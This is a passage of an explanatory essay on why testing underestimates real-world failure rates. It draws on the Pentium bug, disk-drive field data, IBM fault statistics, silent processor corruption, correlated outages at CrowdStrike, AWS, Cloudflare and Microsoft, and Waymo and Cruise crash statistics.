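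Finding the bug was a different problem from estimating how often it occurred. Pratt noted that designers who believe the chip can never reach certain table entries won't write tests for them. Edelman describes a test program by the mathematician William Kahan that concentrates on numbers near the table's boundaries, where mistakes are most likely. Such a program finds bugs sooner, but the share of its divisions that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in real use. The same is true of a chatbot's failure rate on test prompts that developers chose for their difficulty.

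Intel had its own reason to publish a low figure. An error every 27,000 years helped to justify its policy of refusing to replace a chip unless the customer could show a need for accurate division. On December 19 it dropped the policy and offered everyone a new chip. Intel's 1994 annual report recorded a pretax charge of $475 million for replacing and writing off the flawed processors. Gwennap had expected replacements to cost less than $10 million, assuming that Intel would talk most ordinary users out of asking for one. The cost depended on how many people no longer trusted the chip, so even a perfect forecast of wrong divisions would not have predicted it.

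### A million hours between failures

There was no count of Pentium errors in real use to compare with the forecasts. Forecasts for disk drives are easier to check, because owners of large computer systems record the drives they replace. *Disk failures in the real world* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) compared such records for about 100,000 drives with the manufacturers' datasheets.

The datasheets gave a mean time to failure of 1 million to 1.5 million hours. A million hours is 114 years, which means that about one drive should fail each year in a group of 114 running all the time, not that a single drive should last 114 years. The datasheet figures correspond to failure rates of 0.58 to 0.88 percent a year.

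Each year, customers replaced an average of 3.01 percent of drives less than five years old, 3.4 times the highest rate on the datasheets. The rate ranged from 0.5 to 13.5 percent across groups of drives. A data centre with 100,000 drives that used the highest datasheet rate to plan for 880 replacements a year would have needed about 3,000 at the average rate.

Manufacturers can't test a new drive model for a century, so they estimate its failure rate from earlier products or from accelerated tests. In these tests, they run many drives under stress for a short time and convert the result to a yearly rate. The conversion depends on assumptions about temperature, workload and handling that may not hold in a real data centre.

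A short test also reveals little about ageing. By the rule of three, running 1,000 drives for about four months without a failure supports a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the mean time to failure is at least a million hours. This calculation treats 1,000 drives running for four months as equivalent to 70 drives running for five years, which is right only if drives don't wear out.

Schroeder and Gibson found that disk drives wear out early. In one system with five years of records, the replacement rate was no higher than the datasheet rate in the first year, but 7 to 10 times as high in the fourth and fifth. An estimate based on tests of new drives could have been accurate for the first year but far too low for the life of the system.

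### What counts as a failed drive

Customers and manufacturers also disagree about which drives have failed. Schroeder and Gibson counted replacements, and a customer may replace a drive because one operation took too long. The manufacturer may then test the drive and find nothing wrong. One manufacturer reported finding no problem with 43 percent of returned drives.

Removing 43 percent of the replacements would lower the average rate from 3.01 to 1.7 percent, still about twice the highest datasheet rate. By this estimate, the definition of failure accounts for a factor of about 1.75 in the gap, and everything else, including age and operating conditions, accounts for a factor of about 2. The definition may matter less than this, because a drive that passes the manufacturer's test might still fail under the customer's workload.

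Some omissions made the observed failure rate lower than the true one. At one site, a lubricant broke down and caused frequent errors when drives wrote data. In October 2006, the customer had 11,000 drives replaced, about a tenth of all the drives in the study, but the records do not include them as failures.

Manufacturers have defended their figures. Seagate's *Actual enterprise drive reliability meets expectations* cites a study of 39,000 NetApp storage systems in which about 1 percent of drives failed each year. That rate corresponds to a mean time to failure of 876,000 hours, which is close to a million. But Seagate specified 1.6 million hours, or 0.55 percent a year, for its own Savvio drive. The study supports the lower end of the manufacturers' claims much better than the upper end.

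Recent failure rates in the field are lower than those in the 2007 study. Backblaze (2026), a cloud-storage company that publishes its drive records, reported a rate of 1.36 percent for 2025 across more than 344,000 drives. Doyle (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* that 1,498 of the company's 354,415 drives failed between April and June 2026, or about 16 a day, for an annual rate of 1.73 percent.

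These averages depend on the mix of drives, much as a chatbot's failure rate depends on its mix of messages. In the 2026 figures, a large group of 22-terabyte drives with an average age of 19 months had an annual failure rate of 0.55 percent, while one 12-terabyte model with an average age of seven years had a rate of 7.63 percent. Age doesn't explain all the variation. A Seagate model averaging one year old had a rate of 3.3 percent, and another averaging more than nine years old had a rate of 2.46 percent.

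The definition of failure also affects the figures. Backblaze generally counts a drive as failed if it disappears from the daily records and has not returned by the end of the quarter, unless repair records show otherwise. In the third quarter of 2025, one Toshiba model appeared to fail at 16.95 percent a year because staff had taken drives out to update their firmware. That model made up less than 2 percent of the fleet but about a sixth of the recorded failures. The fleet's failure rate rose that quarter from 1.36 to 1.55 percent, but without the Toshiba model it would have fallen to about 1.3 percent.

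## Rare faults spread across millions of machines

Even tests that match real use exactly usually miss rare faults, so these stay in the program after developers have found and fixed most of the frequent ones. A large program may contain hundreds of rare faults at release, and the developer has no test failures from which to estimate how often any of them will cause a failure in use.

### Faults that trouble one user every 5,000 years

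In a 1984 study of this problem at IBM, Edward Adams examined several years of failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used software products and traced each failure to its origin. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints his results, which sort the faults by how long one user would wait, on average, for a fault to cause a failure. The second and third columns below are averages for the nine products. The last column, calculated separately, shows how likely each fault is to appear in 100 machine-years of testing, such as 100 machines running for a year.

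| Average wait for one user | Share of faults | Share of failures | Chance of appearing in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% | 2% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% | 6% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% | 18% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% | 47% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% | 86% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% | 99.8% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% | practically certain |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% | practically certain |

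Each of a third of the faults would cause a failure for a given user about once in 5,000 years. The two most frequent classes contain 1.4 percent of the faults but account for 53.7 percent of the failures. That share of failures is the one expected for a typical user, calculated from the estimated times between failures rather than from a count of reported failures.

Suppose a program has 1,000 faults in these proportions. One user would see about 8.4 failures a year. If the developer tests for 100 machine-years and correctly fixes every fault that appears, testing removes about 190 faults, and the user's failures fall by 88 percent, to about one a year. Another 100 machine-years would find only about 80 more faults and cut the remaining failures by a third. More than 700 faults would remain, nearly all of them in the four rarest classes. Mathematics limits what any failure-free run can establish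 about them.

Suppose a program has 1,000 faults, all from the rarest class, each of which causes a failure on a given machine once every 5,000 years on average. One user would wait an average of five years for any of them to cause a failure. On one million machines, they would cause 1,000 × 1,000,000 / 5,000 = 200,000 failures a year, or about 550 a day. Each fault would cause only 200 failures a year, so fixing one would reduce the total by a tenth of a percent. A single fault from the most frequent class would cause about 630,000 failures a year on the same machines, but it would be much easier to find, and fixing it would prevent all of those failures.

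Adams concluded that once software had been in use for some hundreds of months, a typical user would do better to install fixes for most remaining faults only after those faults caused trouble, because fixes can introduce new faults. This is sensible advice for someone with one machine, but a company with a million machines might reasonably decide differently about the same fault.

Adams's figures probably understate the share of very rare faults, because they include only faults that IBM had found and fixed. The figures are also old, but few newer ones can replace them. *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, calls the data set tiny but one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had those records because it charged customers by machine use.

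An experiment in *Software reliability* supports the general pattern. The experimenters ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs and found that the failure rates of individual errors varied widely, contrary to the assumptions of many popular reliability models. The logarithm of the overall failure rate fell almost linearly with the number of errors corrected, so each correction removed roughly the same fraction of the remaining failures.

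The number of faults found in testing can also mislead developers about the number left. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a study of two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults found before release were in modules that had almost no faults in later use. This was probably because testers had examined those modules thoroughly and the others poorly, though the study had no record of testing effort to confirm it.

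### Error handlers that fail when needed

Cobb and Mills used Adams's figures to argue for drawing tests from the operational profile, so that they reflect ordinary use. They calculated that fixing a bug found this way would lengthen the average time between failures 21 times as much as fixing one found by tests designed to cover every path through the program. But this calculation treats all failures as equally serious. Error-handling code runs only after something else has gone wrong, so tests based on ordinary use seldom reach it, and bugs in it can be among the most damaging.

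Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five systems that store or process data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data. In 92 percent of these, the software had detected and signalled an error that need not have been fatal, and then handled it wrongly. Only 25 percent of the less serious failures involved bad error handling.

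In 25 percent of the catastrophic failures, the error handler ignored the error or only logged it, and in another 2 percent it contained a note such as "TODO" where the code should have been. Together these were about 13 of the 48 cases. One unfinished handler in MapReduce left jobs hanging after a rare restart of the program that allocates computing resources, and a user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to clear the hung jobs. In a further 8 percent of cases, a handler meant for one serious error also caught milder ones and shut down the whole cluster.

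These failures were rare because of the events needed to trigger them, not because they needed thousands of machines. Of the 198 failures, 77 percent required more than one event, usually in a particular order, but 98 percent could occur on three machines or fewer. In one HDFS failure, a user uploaded a file and then added to it, and an operator then started another storage machine. Each step is routine, but in that order they left the system unable to make a backup copy of the data.

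A programmer who leaves an error handler empty may believe that the error will never occur. One HBase failure comes close to showing such a belief. A handler shut down the entire cluster if it received a particular error while recording that a part of the database had been opened. A comment in the code explained that the part was already open. Shutting down the cluster would be reasonable if this could happen only when something was badly wrong. But it also happened when a server died at an awkward moment and a second server opened the same part of the database, so the handler turned a recoverable problem into an outage.

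Other handlers are harder to interpret. Four of the five systems were written in Java, whose compiler makes programmers provide handlers for many kinds of error. A programmer may leave one empty just to get the program to compile. A "TODO" note shows that the programmer knew the work was unfinished. All but one of the handlers that ignored an error still logged it, which suggests that the programmers did not think the error was impossible. Yuan and colleagues thought the developers were good at anticipating errors but often "simply sloppy" in handling them. They did not examine how likely the developers thought each error was, and they studied only handlers involved in failures, so their figures do not show what share of all handlers are faulty.

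The effort of testing does not excuse many of these faults. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests or careful code review could have caught the faults behind 58 percent of the catastrophic failures. In 23 percent, any test that ran every statement in the error handler would have exposed the fault, because the handler failed whenever it ran. Testers could start at the handler and work backwards to find inputs that reach it, without waiting for a rare sequence of events. This approach is closer to the path-covering tests that Cobb and Mills criticised, but it can expose a rare fault that takes down the whole system.

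Yuan and colleagues also built a program that looks for empty, unfinished and overly broad error handlers without running the code. It found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice in nine systems, and the systems' developers had confirmed or fixed 143 of these 500 findings by publication. The researchers estimated that the program could have prevented more than 30 percent of the catastrophic failures in their sample.

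### Processors that silently miscalculate

Even a correct program can fail if the processor miscalculates. Most system software assumes that processor cores, which carry out a program's instructions, are "fail-stop", meaning that a faulty core halts instead of continuing with wrong answers. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported that Google had found a few cores per several thousand machines that broke this assumption. They called these cores "mercurial" and wrote that manufacturing tests had missed the defects, and that often the only symptom was a wrong result.

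Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* describes one such core. When software calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 and dropped the decimals, core 59 gave 0 instead of 156, though it correctly gave 142 for 1.1 to the power of 52. The software used such calculations to find the sizes of compressed files. When it got 0 for a file that wasn't empty, it skipped decompression, and the file went missing from a database. Unlike the Pentium bug, which affected every copy of the chip, this defect was in one core, and it appeared only with certain numbers. Once Meta's engineers knew which calculation to test, they found more machines that failed it.

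*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that more than 18 months of testing at Meta found hundreds of faulty processors across hundreds of thousands of machines. In *Veritas* (2025), Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues used six years of Meta's test data to put the proportion of defective processors at about one in a thousand. This figure does not measure how often those processors make mistakes. Chatzopoulos and colleagues said there was no public data on how often corruption occurred in large fleets, so they used simulations to compare the risk in different processor designs.

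*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives part of the missing rate. "Test escapes" are defective chips that pass the manufacturer's tests. In system-level tests, known defective processors produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or one every 1,220 hours. At that rate, a one-hour test would have less than one chance in a thousand of exposing a bad chip, and a 95 percent chance would take about five months of testing. A test aimed at the right calculation, like the one Meta's engineers used, could be much faster.

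If one in a thousand processors is defective and each defective one makes an error every 1,220 hours, a fleet of a million processors produces roughly 20 wrong outputs a day. That averages one error per processor every 139 years, but no processor fails at that rate, because 999 in every thousand have no such defect and the other makes an error about every seven weeks. The true count could be much higher, because the estimate uses the median error rate among defective chips and a few may be far worse.

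Chip designers did plan for some silent errors. According to Chatzopoulos and colleagues, they concentrated on high-energy particles, which can briefly upset a circuit, and protected memory inside the processor with error-correcting codes. They usually left arithmetic circuits unprotected because checking every result could slow the chip down. In doing so they partly accepted a risk, but they also relied on manufacturing tests to catch nearly all permanent defects. The large cloud companies found more bad processors than they expected, which suggests that someone had also misjudged how common these defects were.

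### What a large database detects

Spanner, Google's main database, handles well over a billion queries a second. *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System* (Bacon, 2022) reported that Spanner detected or prevented silent corruption several times a week. If "several" means five, that is less than one case per 120 trillion queries. The number of undetected errors is unknown.

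Google's engineers noticed the problem because they investigated every Spanner crash and found some whose only common feature was the machine. Software bugs usually recur on many machines, so repeated unrelated crashes on one machine suggest faulty hardware. A failed data check and an operating-system crash nine months earlier might be enough to judge a machine faulty. Before the engineers recognised the pattern, technicians often tested bad machines, found nothing wrong and put them back into service.

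Bacon used a simple model to estimate how much damage a bad chip does before engineers remove it. Suppose they remove a chip after two detected errors, and that for every ten detected errors there is one undetected error that corrupts a user's data. Each bad chip then causes 0.2 corruptions on average, and a thousand bad chips cause 200. These numbers don't depend on how often a chip fails, because a chip that fails ten times as often corrupts data ten times as fast, but engineers catch it in a tenth of the time. The exception is a chip that fails so seldom that it reaches the end of its normal service life before engineers catch it. Bacon said that engineers usually removed bad chips within weeks or months, well before then.

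One fix can remove a software bug from every machine, but each defective chip needs its own diagnosis and replacement, so the work of dealing with bad hardware grows with the fleet. Google had reduced the number of corruption events per second of processor time, but Spanner's growth had offset the gain. Bacon still thought software bugs were the greater danger, especially those rare enough to get through testing but frequent enough to do serious damage. Bad hardware made these bugs harder to find. Engineers had mistaken at least one very rare software failure for a hardware error, and the bug had reached users as a result.

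### Corruption in AI training

AI training is especially exposed to silent errors because thousands of chips work on one model and repeatedly combine their results, so a wrong number from one chip can spread. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes* also covers machine-learning chips. Researchers added checks to thousands of training jobs, covering 1 percent of their running time, and found a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours among known defective chips. That is about one error per chip every 45 days, close to the rate for ordinary processors.

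*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), summarising Meta's experience, says that developers can expect a silent corruption event every one to two weeks in large training runs. It also says Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors. If one in a thousand of these were defective and made errors at the median rate, together they would produce a wrong output about every three days. The two figures are reasonably close, given that the one-in-a-thousand estimate comes from ordinary processors and that Meta may have removed bad chips or missed some errors.

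New hardware can bring new defects into a fleet whose operators thought they knew its failure rate. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta added AMD's MI350X chips to a training fleet that had used only Nvidia's. Three new kinds of failure appeared at scale: silent corruption and two kinds of memory fault. As engineers dealt with them, the rate of failed training jobs fell to less than half its peak, though Meta did not publish a separate rate for corruption. Across tens of models trained on both makes of chip, the final training losses, which measure a model's prediction errors, differed by no more than 0.3 percent. That comparison would probably have revealed corruption serious enough to spoil a model, but not an occasional wrong number with little effect on the result.

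## One defect, many failures at once

A defective processor core corrupts data on one machine, but a software fault is present in every copy of the program. If something triggers the fault in all the copies at once, the failures come in a burst, which developers can't foresee from the expected number of failures.

Suppose two online services each have an expected count of 100 failures a year. In the first, about 100 users a year run into separate problems. In the second, a shared fault has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of hitting 100,000 users at once, which also gives an expected count of 100 (100,000 × 1/1,000).

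| | Separate failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count per year | 100 | 100 |
| Most years | 80 to 120 | 0 |
| Worst year in a thousand | about 130 | 100,000 |
| Chance of ten years without a failure | practically zero | 99% |

A help desk that can handle ten users a day would easily keep up with the first service, but it would need 27 years to help everyone affected by the second service's one bad day.

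The developer of the second service will probably see ten years without a failure and may conclude that the fault doesn't exist. Having many users doesn't help, because the fault hits all of them or none. Musa and Ackerman's measure of exposure, total processor time across all machines, works when each machine fails separately. For a fault that strikes every machine together, ten failure-free years on a million machines amount to only ten trials, which leaves an upper bound on its probability of about 26 percent a year.

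### When spare copies fail together

Engineers often protect a service by running spare copies. If each of three servers is down for a thousandth of the time, and they fail independently, all three are down together for a billionth of the time. But suppose 1 percent of each server's downtime comes from a shared software fault that stops all three at once. All three are then down together for at least 1/100,000 of the time, 10,000 times the first estimate. Testing a single server can't reveal the difference, because its total downtime is the same in both cases.

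One proposed remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's answer. It works well if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and checked the answers against a thoroughly tested 28th program.

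The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 percent of cases. Most were more reliable than their authors had estimated. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would be expected in only about 126 cases. Three or more failed together in 704 cases, when less than one would be expected. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

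By these counts, a single program failed on average in about 700 of the million cases. If three programs chosen at random vote, and two failures are enough to spoil the result, the vote fails in about 37 cases. Voting therefore cuts failures by a factor of about 19, which may well be worth the cost. An engineer who assumed the programs fail independently would have expected about one failed vote in a million, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

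Some students made the same mistake when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. They tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. One program failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and the first failed in every case where the second did. But programs with the same mistake don't always fail on the same cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but only eight cases made more than one of them fail.

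The programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still be useful. Some of its supporters criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said these critics had described the experiment inaccurately.

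Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for extremely reliable systems, experiments cannot justify the assumption that versions fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 uses, independence predicts a joint failure once in 10 billion. By the rule of three, supporting a rate that low would take 30 billion tests without a joint failure.

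Cost used to be a major obstacle to N-version programming. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people are experimenting with many versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The extra versions will add little reliability if they fail on the same inputs.

### CrowdStrike's missing value

CrowdStrike's security software runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends the software small files describing new signs of attack, which lets the company respond to threats without changing the program. In February 2024 it introduced a type of file with 21 fields, each holding a pattern to compare with a value from the computer, but the program supplied only 20 values.

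CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why testing missed this mismatch. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases that the company had chosen to represent normal operation. The 21st field contained a wildcard in all 12 cases and in the first several files sent to customers. A wildcard matches anything, so the program did not need to read the missing value.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a specific pattern in its 21st field. CrowdStrike's program tried to read a 21st value from a shorter list, and Windows crashed. The company's checking tool had approved the file because the tool's designers assumed that the program supplied 21 values. The crash disabled millions of Windows computers around the world, according to The Hacker News (2024). Ten days later, about 99 percent of the usual number of computers were online.

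The failure rate before July 19 was zero, and developers could not have used that rate to predict what would happen when the input changed. Running the earlier files a billion more times would not have exposed the fault, but a single test with a specific pattern in the last field would have.

### Amazon's empty address

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services began in DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services rely on. No new release triggered it. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. One Amazon program plans which addresses the directory should list, and three copies of a second program apply the plans. Amazon runs the copies in separate locations so that the work can continue if one fails.

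Before applying a plan, each copy checks once that the plan is newer than the one already in use. The designers in effect assumed that this would still be true when the copy finished, which was normally safe because the work was quick. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened on October 19, when one copy was unusually slow. A second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then replaced the new plan with its old one, which the second copy deleted. This left the directory with no address for DynamoDB in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, and none of the copies could repair the entry.

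Customers could not open new connections to the database there for almost three hours. They had problems starting new virtual servers until the following afternoon, although servers already running kept working. Amazon's management software had lost regular contact with many physical servers. When the database returned, the software tried to reconnect to so many of them that its attempts timed out before it could finish. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this. The outage also disrupted Prime streaming, Amazon Music and the messaging service Signal, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*.

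This fault could occur only because more than one copy was running, although having three copies would have protected the directory if one had stopped. Amazon switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, so customers elsewhere had probably faced the same risk.

### Cloudflare's limit of 200

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and helps them block bots. Its software scores each request using a list of traits called features. In November 2025 the list had about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200. This margin looks generous if engineers add features a few at a time.

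On November 18, engineers changed the permissions in a database, and the query that produced the list began returning duplicates. The people who wrote the query had assumed it would have access to only one set of tables. The list grew past 200 entries, and the software stopped with an error instead of ignoring the extra ones. Cloudflare (2025) said the list at least doubled, though it would have to more than triple to grow from 60 entries to over 200.

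Cloudflare sent a new list to its entire network every few minutes, so the fault stopped most of its core traffic. The main disruption lasted about three hours and was the company's worst outage since 2019. The engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, one part of the database at a time. Each new list was good or bad depending on which part ran the query, and every machine received it either way. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, and at first the engineers suspected an attack.

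### A fault that waited for heavy traffic

A Microsoft 365 outage that began on November 12, 2026, affected users for almost 24 hours and kept most Exchange Online users from reaching their mailboxes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Within about an hour, people had reported problems in 74 countries and territories.

Microsoft had begun installing the faulty update in July on the servers that direct traffic to its services. The update passed load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The fault made parts of the software wait for one another under heavy load, and it was worse on machines with more processor cores. The tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores, Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. The test labs also used a different mix of traffic, according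 to Spiker (2026) in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*.

Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat service, then moved to these servers while North American use was at its daily peak and nearly 14 percent of the servers' capacity was out of service. The preliminary report attributed the lost capacity to an unrelated problem, but the final report attributed it to planned maintenance. Microsoft (2026) said the combination was within normal operating limits and would not have caused an outage without the fault.

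When one of Microsoft's servers stopped responding, its traffic moved to others with the same fault, and within two hours more than 80 percent of the company's servers had stopped responding. If 14 of 100 servers are down, each of the remaining 86 carries about 16 percent more traffic. If half of those then fail, the load on each survivor doubles. Each failure makes the next more likely, so multiplying the servers' separate failure rates would badly underestimate the risk of losing most of them.

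*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists this outage among nine major ones in a single week. Others affected Apple, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency. Bank executives and the agency told Congress that work to fix security flaws had caused the outages. If so, companies that share no software fault can still fail at the same time because they are all making urgent changes. But Hochstein found explicit reports of such a cause only for the agency's outage, and several of the companies had published few details.

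### Releasing to a few users first

Companies can limit a burst of failures by releasing a change in stages. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company releases new software to its own employees first, then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans. If measurements at any stage show a problem, an automatic system restores the old version.

If an update crashes every machine that installs it, a company with a million machines can limit the damage by releasing it to 1 percent of them first. If the company stops there, 10,000 machines crash instead of a million. Releasing in stages would have made CrowdStrike's faulty file easy to catch, and CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files this way.

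In November 2025 Cloudflare released software in stages, but not configuration files like the list of features. It sent these files to the whole network within seconds so that it could respond quickly when attackers changed tactics. It later called this practice a serious gap. On December 5 another configuration change disrupted 28 percent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. By May 2026 the company had extended staged release to configuration changes. Cloudflare said that the November fault would now reach only a small percentage of traffic, and that its software would go back to the last good file if it could not read a new one.

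Staged release is much less effective against rare failures. If an update causes one failure per 10 million messages in a chatbot that handles a billion messages a day, a stage covering 1 percent of messages would have to run for three days to have a 95 percent chance of producing even one failure. Engineers might not notice that failure among the chatbot's other errors.

A fault can also pass every stage of a release because its trigger is absent. A program that sets an expiry date by adding one to the year works until February 29, when it produces a date that doesn't exist. If a company releases it in stages over two weeks in October, every stage will go well, and every copy will fail on the next February 29.

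Microsoft's fault appeared only under heavy load, which a small early stage may never produce. By then the faulty update was months old, so undoing recent changes could not remove it. Engineers had to write a new update to restore the old behaviour.

Google's outage of June 2025 involved a rare configuration. In the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025), engineers released new code region by region, but nothing in any region used the part that later failed. Two weeks after the release, someone added a policy with blank fields, and the policy spread worldwide within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, and the service crashed repeatedly. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google said it would have caught the problem if it had also switched on the feature gradually. The regional release controlled only where the code was installed,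 not when it started to run.

The system that manages the stages can also have faults. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* describes an earlier Microsoft outage in which a latent fault made this system send an update to every stage at once. The same fault had damaged the records needed for automatic recovery, so engineers had to restore the old version by hand.

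## Failures of self-driving cars over millions of miles

Outsiders usually can't check a company's failure rates, because they don't know how often its product fails or how much people use it. Driverless taxis in the United States are an exception. Their operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. The largest operator, Alphabet's Waymo, also publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Outsiders can therefore measure exposure in miles and the failure rate in crashes, injuries or deaths per mile.

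### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher.

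Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes an illustration that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to demonstrate their safety. That is about 270 million miles, and in 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million. Road tests alone could not show before release that the cars were safe, which is one reason developers also simulate dangerous traffic.

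Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of passing this test by driving the required distance without a death. The chance would be 22 percent for cars twice as safe and 74 percent for cars ten times as safe. One death would increase the total distance needed to about 435 million miles, and two would increase it to about 578 million.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) had put the total at just over 220 million three months earlier, so its cars were covering about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, they would have passed 275 million in July and reached roughly 350 million by early December.

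That is still too few miles to show parity on deaths, and Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for them because the result would not be statistically significant. Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes, and the national rate counts deaths regardless of who was at fault. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, where Waymo has done little of its driving, so 1.09 may not be the right target for its cars.

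Injuries are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars could show parity with human drivers by driving fewer than 4 million miles without an injury. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had been in about 180 crashes with injuries by June 2026, enough to estimate the rate of such crashes to within about 15 percent. Only three of those crashes caused a serious injury or a death.

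### Thousands of rare surprises

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that developers may never make driverless cars safe enough by repeatedly driving them and fixing whatever goes wrong. This method works well if a few kinds of surprise cause most of the failures, but hardly works if the surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the failures comes from very many kinds of surprise, each extremely rare.

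Suppose fleets A and B both fail once per million miles, but A can fail in ten ways and B in 10,000. Each developer tests its fleet for 10 million miles, then fixes every kind of failure that occurred.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each causes a failure | once in 10 million miles | once in 10 billion miles |
| Failures in 10 million miles | about 10 | about 10 |
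| Kinds fixed | about 6 | about 10 |
| Fall in the failure rate | 63% | 0.1% |
| Miles needed to halve the rate | 6.9 million | 6.9 billion |

B's developer fixes more faults than A's, but B's failure rate barely falls. At 50 million miles a quarter, halving it would take about 35 years.

The developers can find out which fleet they have by counting repeated failures. The share of failures so far that are the only one of their kind is a good estimate of the share of future failures that will be of a new kind. This share would be about 37 percent in fleet A and close to 100 percent in fleet B. The IBM software that Adams studied was between the two, since the first round of testing removed most of the failures and the next round removed far fewer.

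The example assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise, which may be too pessimistic. A car that learns to stay put for a stopped bus should do so in many situations its developers never saw. If each of the ten fixes in fleet B removed 100 related kinds of surprise, the failure rate would fall by 10 percent. Koopman also wanted cars to detect when they faced something new and respond safely. But the safe response can depend on the surprise, and a robotaxi in San Francisco responded wrongly to one.

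### Cruise's estimate

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software was designed to pull the car out of traffic after many kinds of collision, because a stationary car can cause another crash. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over with the pedestrian underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

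The car could have gone up to 100 feet, according to Luu's notes on an investigation that Cruise and General Motors commissioned. It stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg, and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a sensor fault.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company sent to NHTSA a month later, estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Cruise had reported more than 4 million driverless miles by early September, according to Newsio (2023). Luu's notes describe the crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles. With an exposure of 5 million miles, the two ends of Cruise's range give quite different results:

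| Failure rate | Expected count | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 million miles | 0.5 | 39% |
| Once in 100 million miles | 0.05 | 5% |

One such collision would be unremarkable at the higher rate but would have only a 1-in-20 chance of happening at the lower one. The crash therefore favours the higher rate by about 6 to 1, but it can't exclude the lower one. Taken alone, one event in 5 million miles is compatible at 95 percent confidence with any rate from about once in 900,000 miles to once in 200 million, a range that includes a rate ten times Cruise's highest figure.

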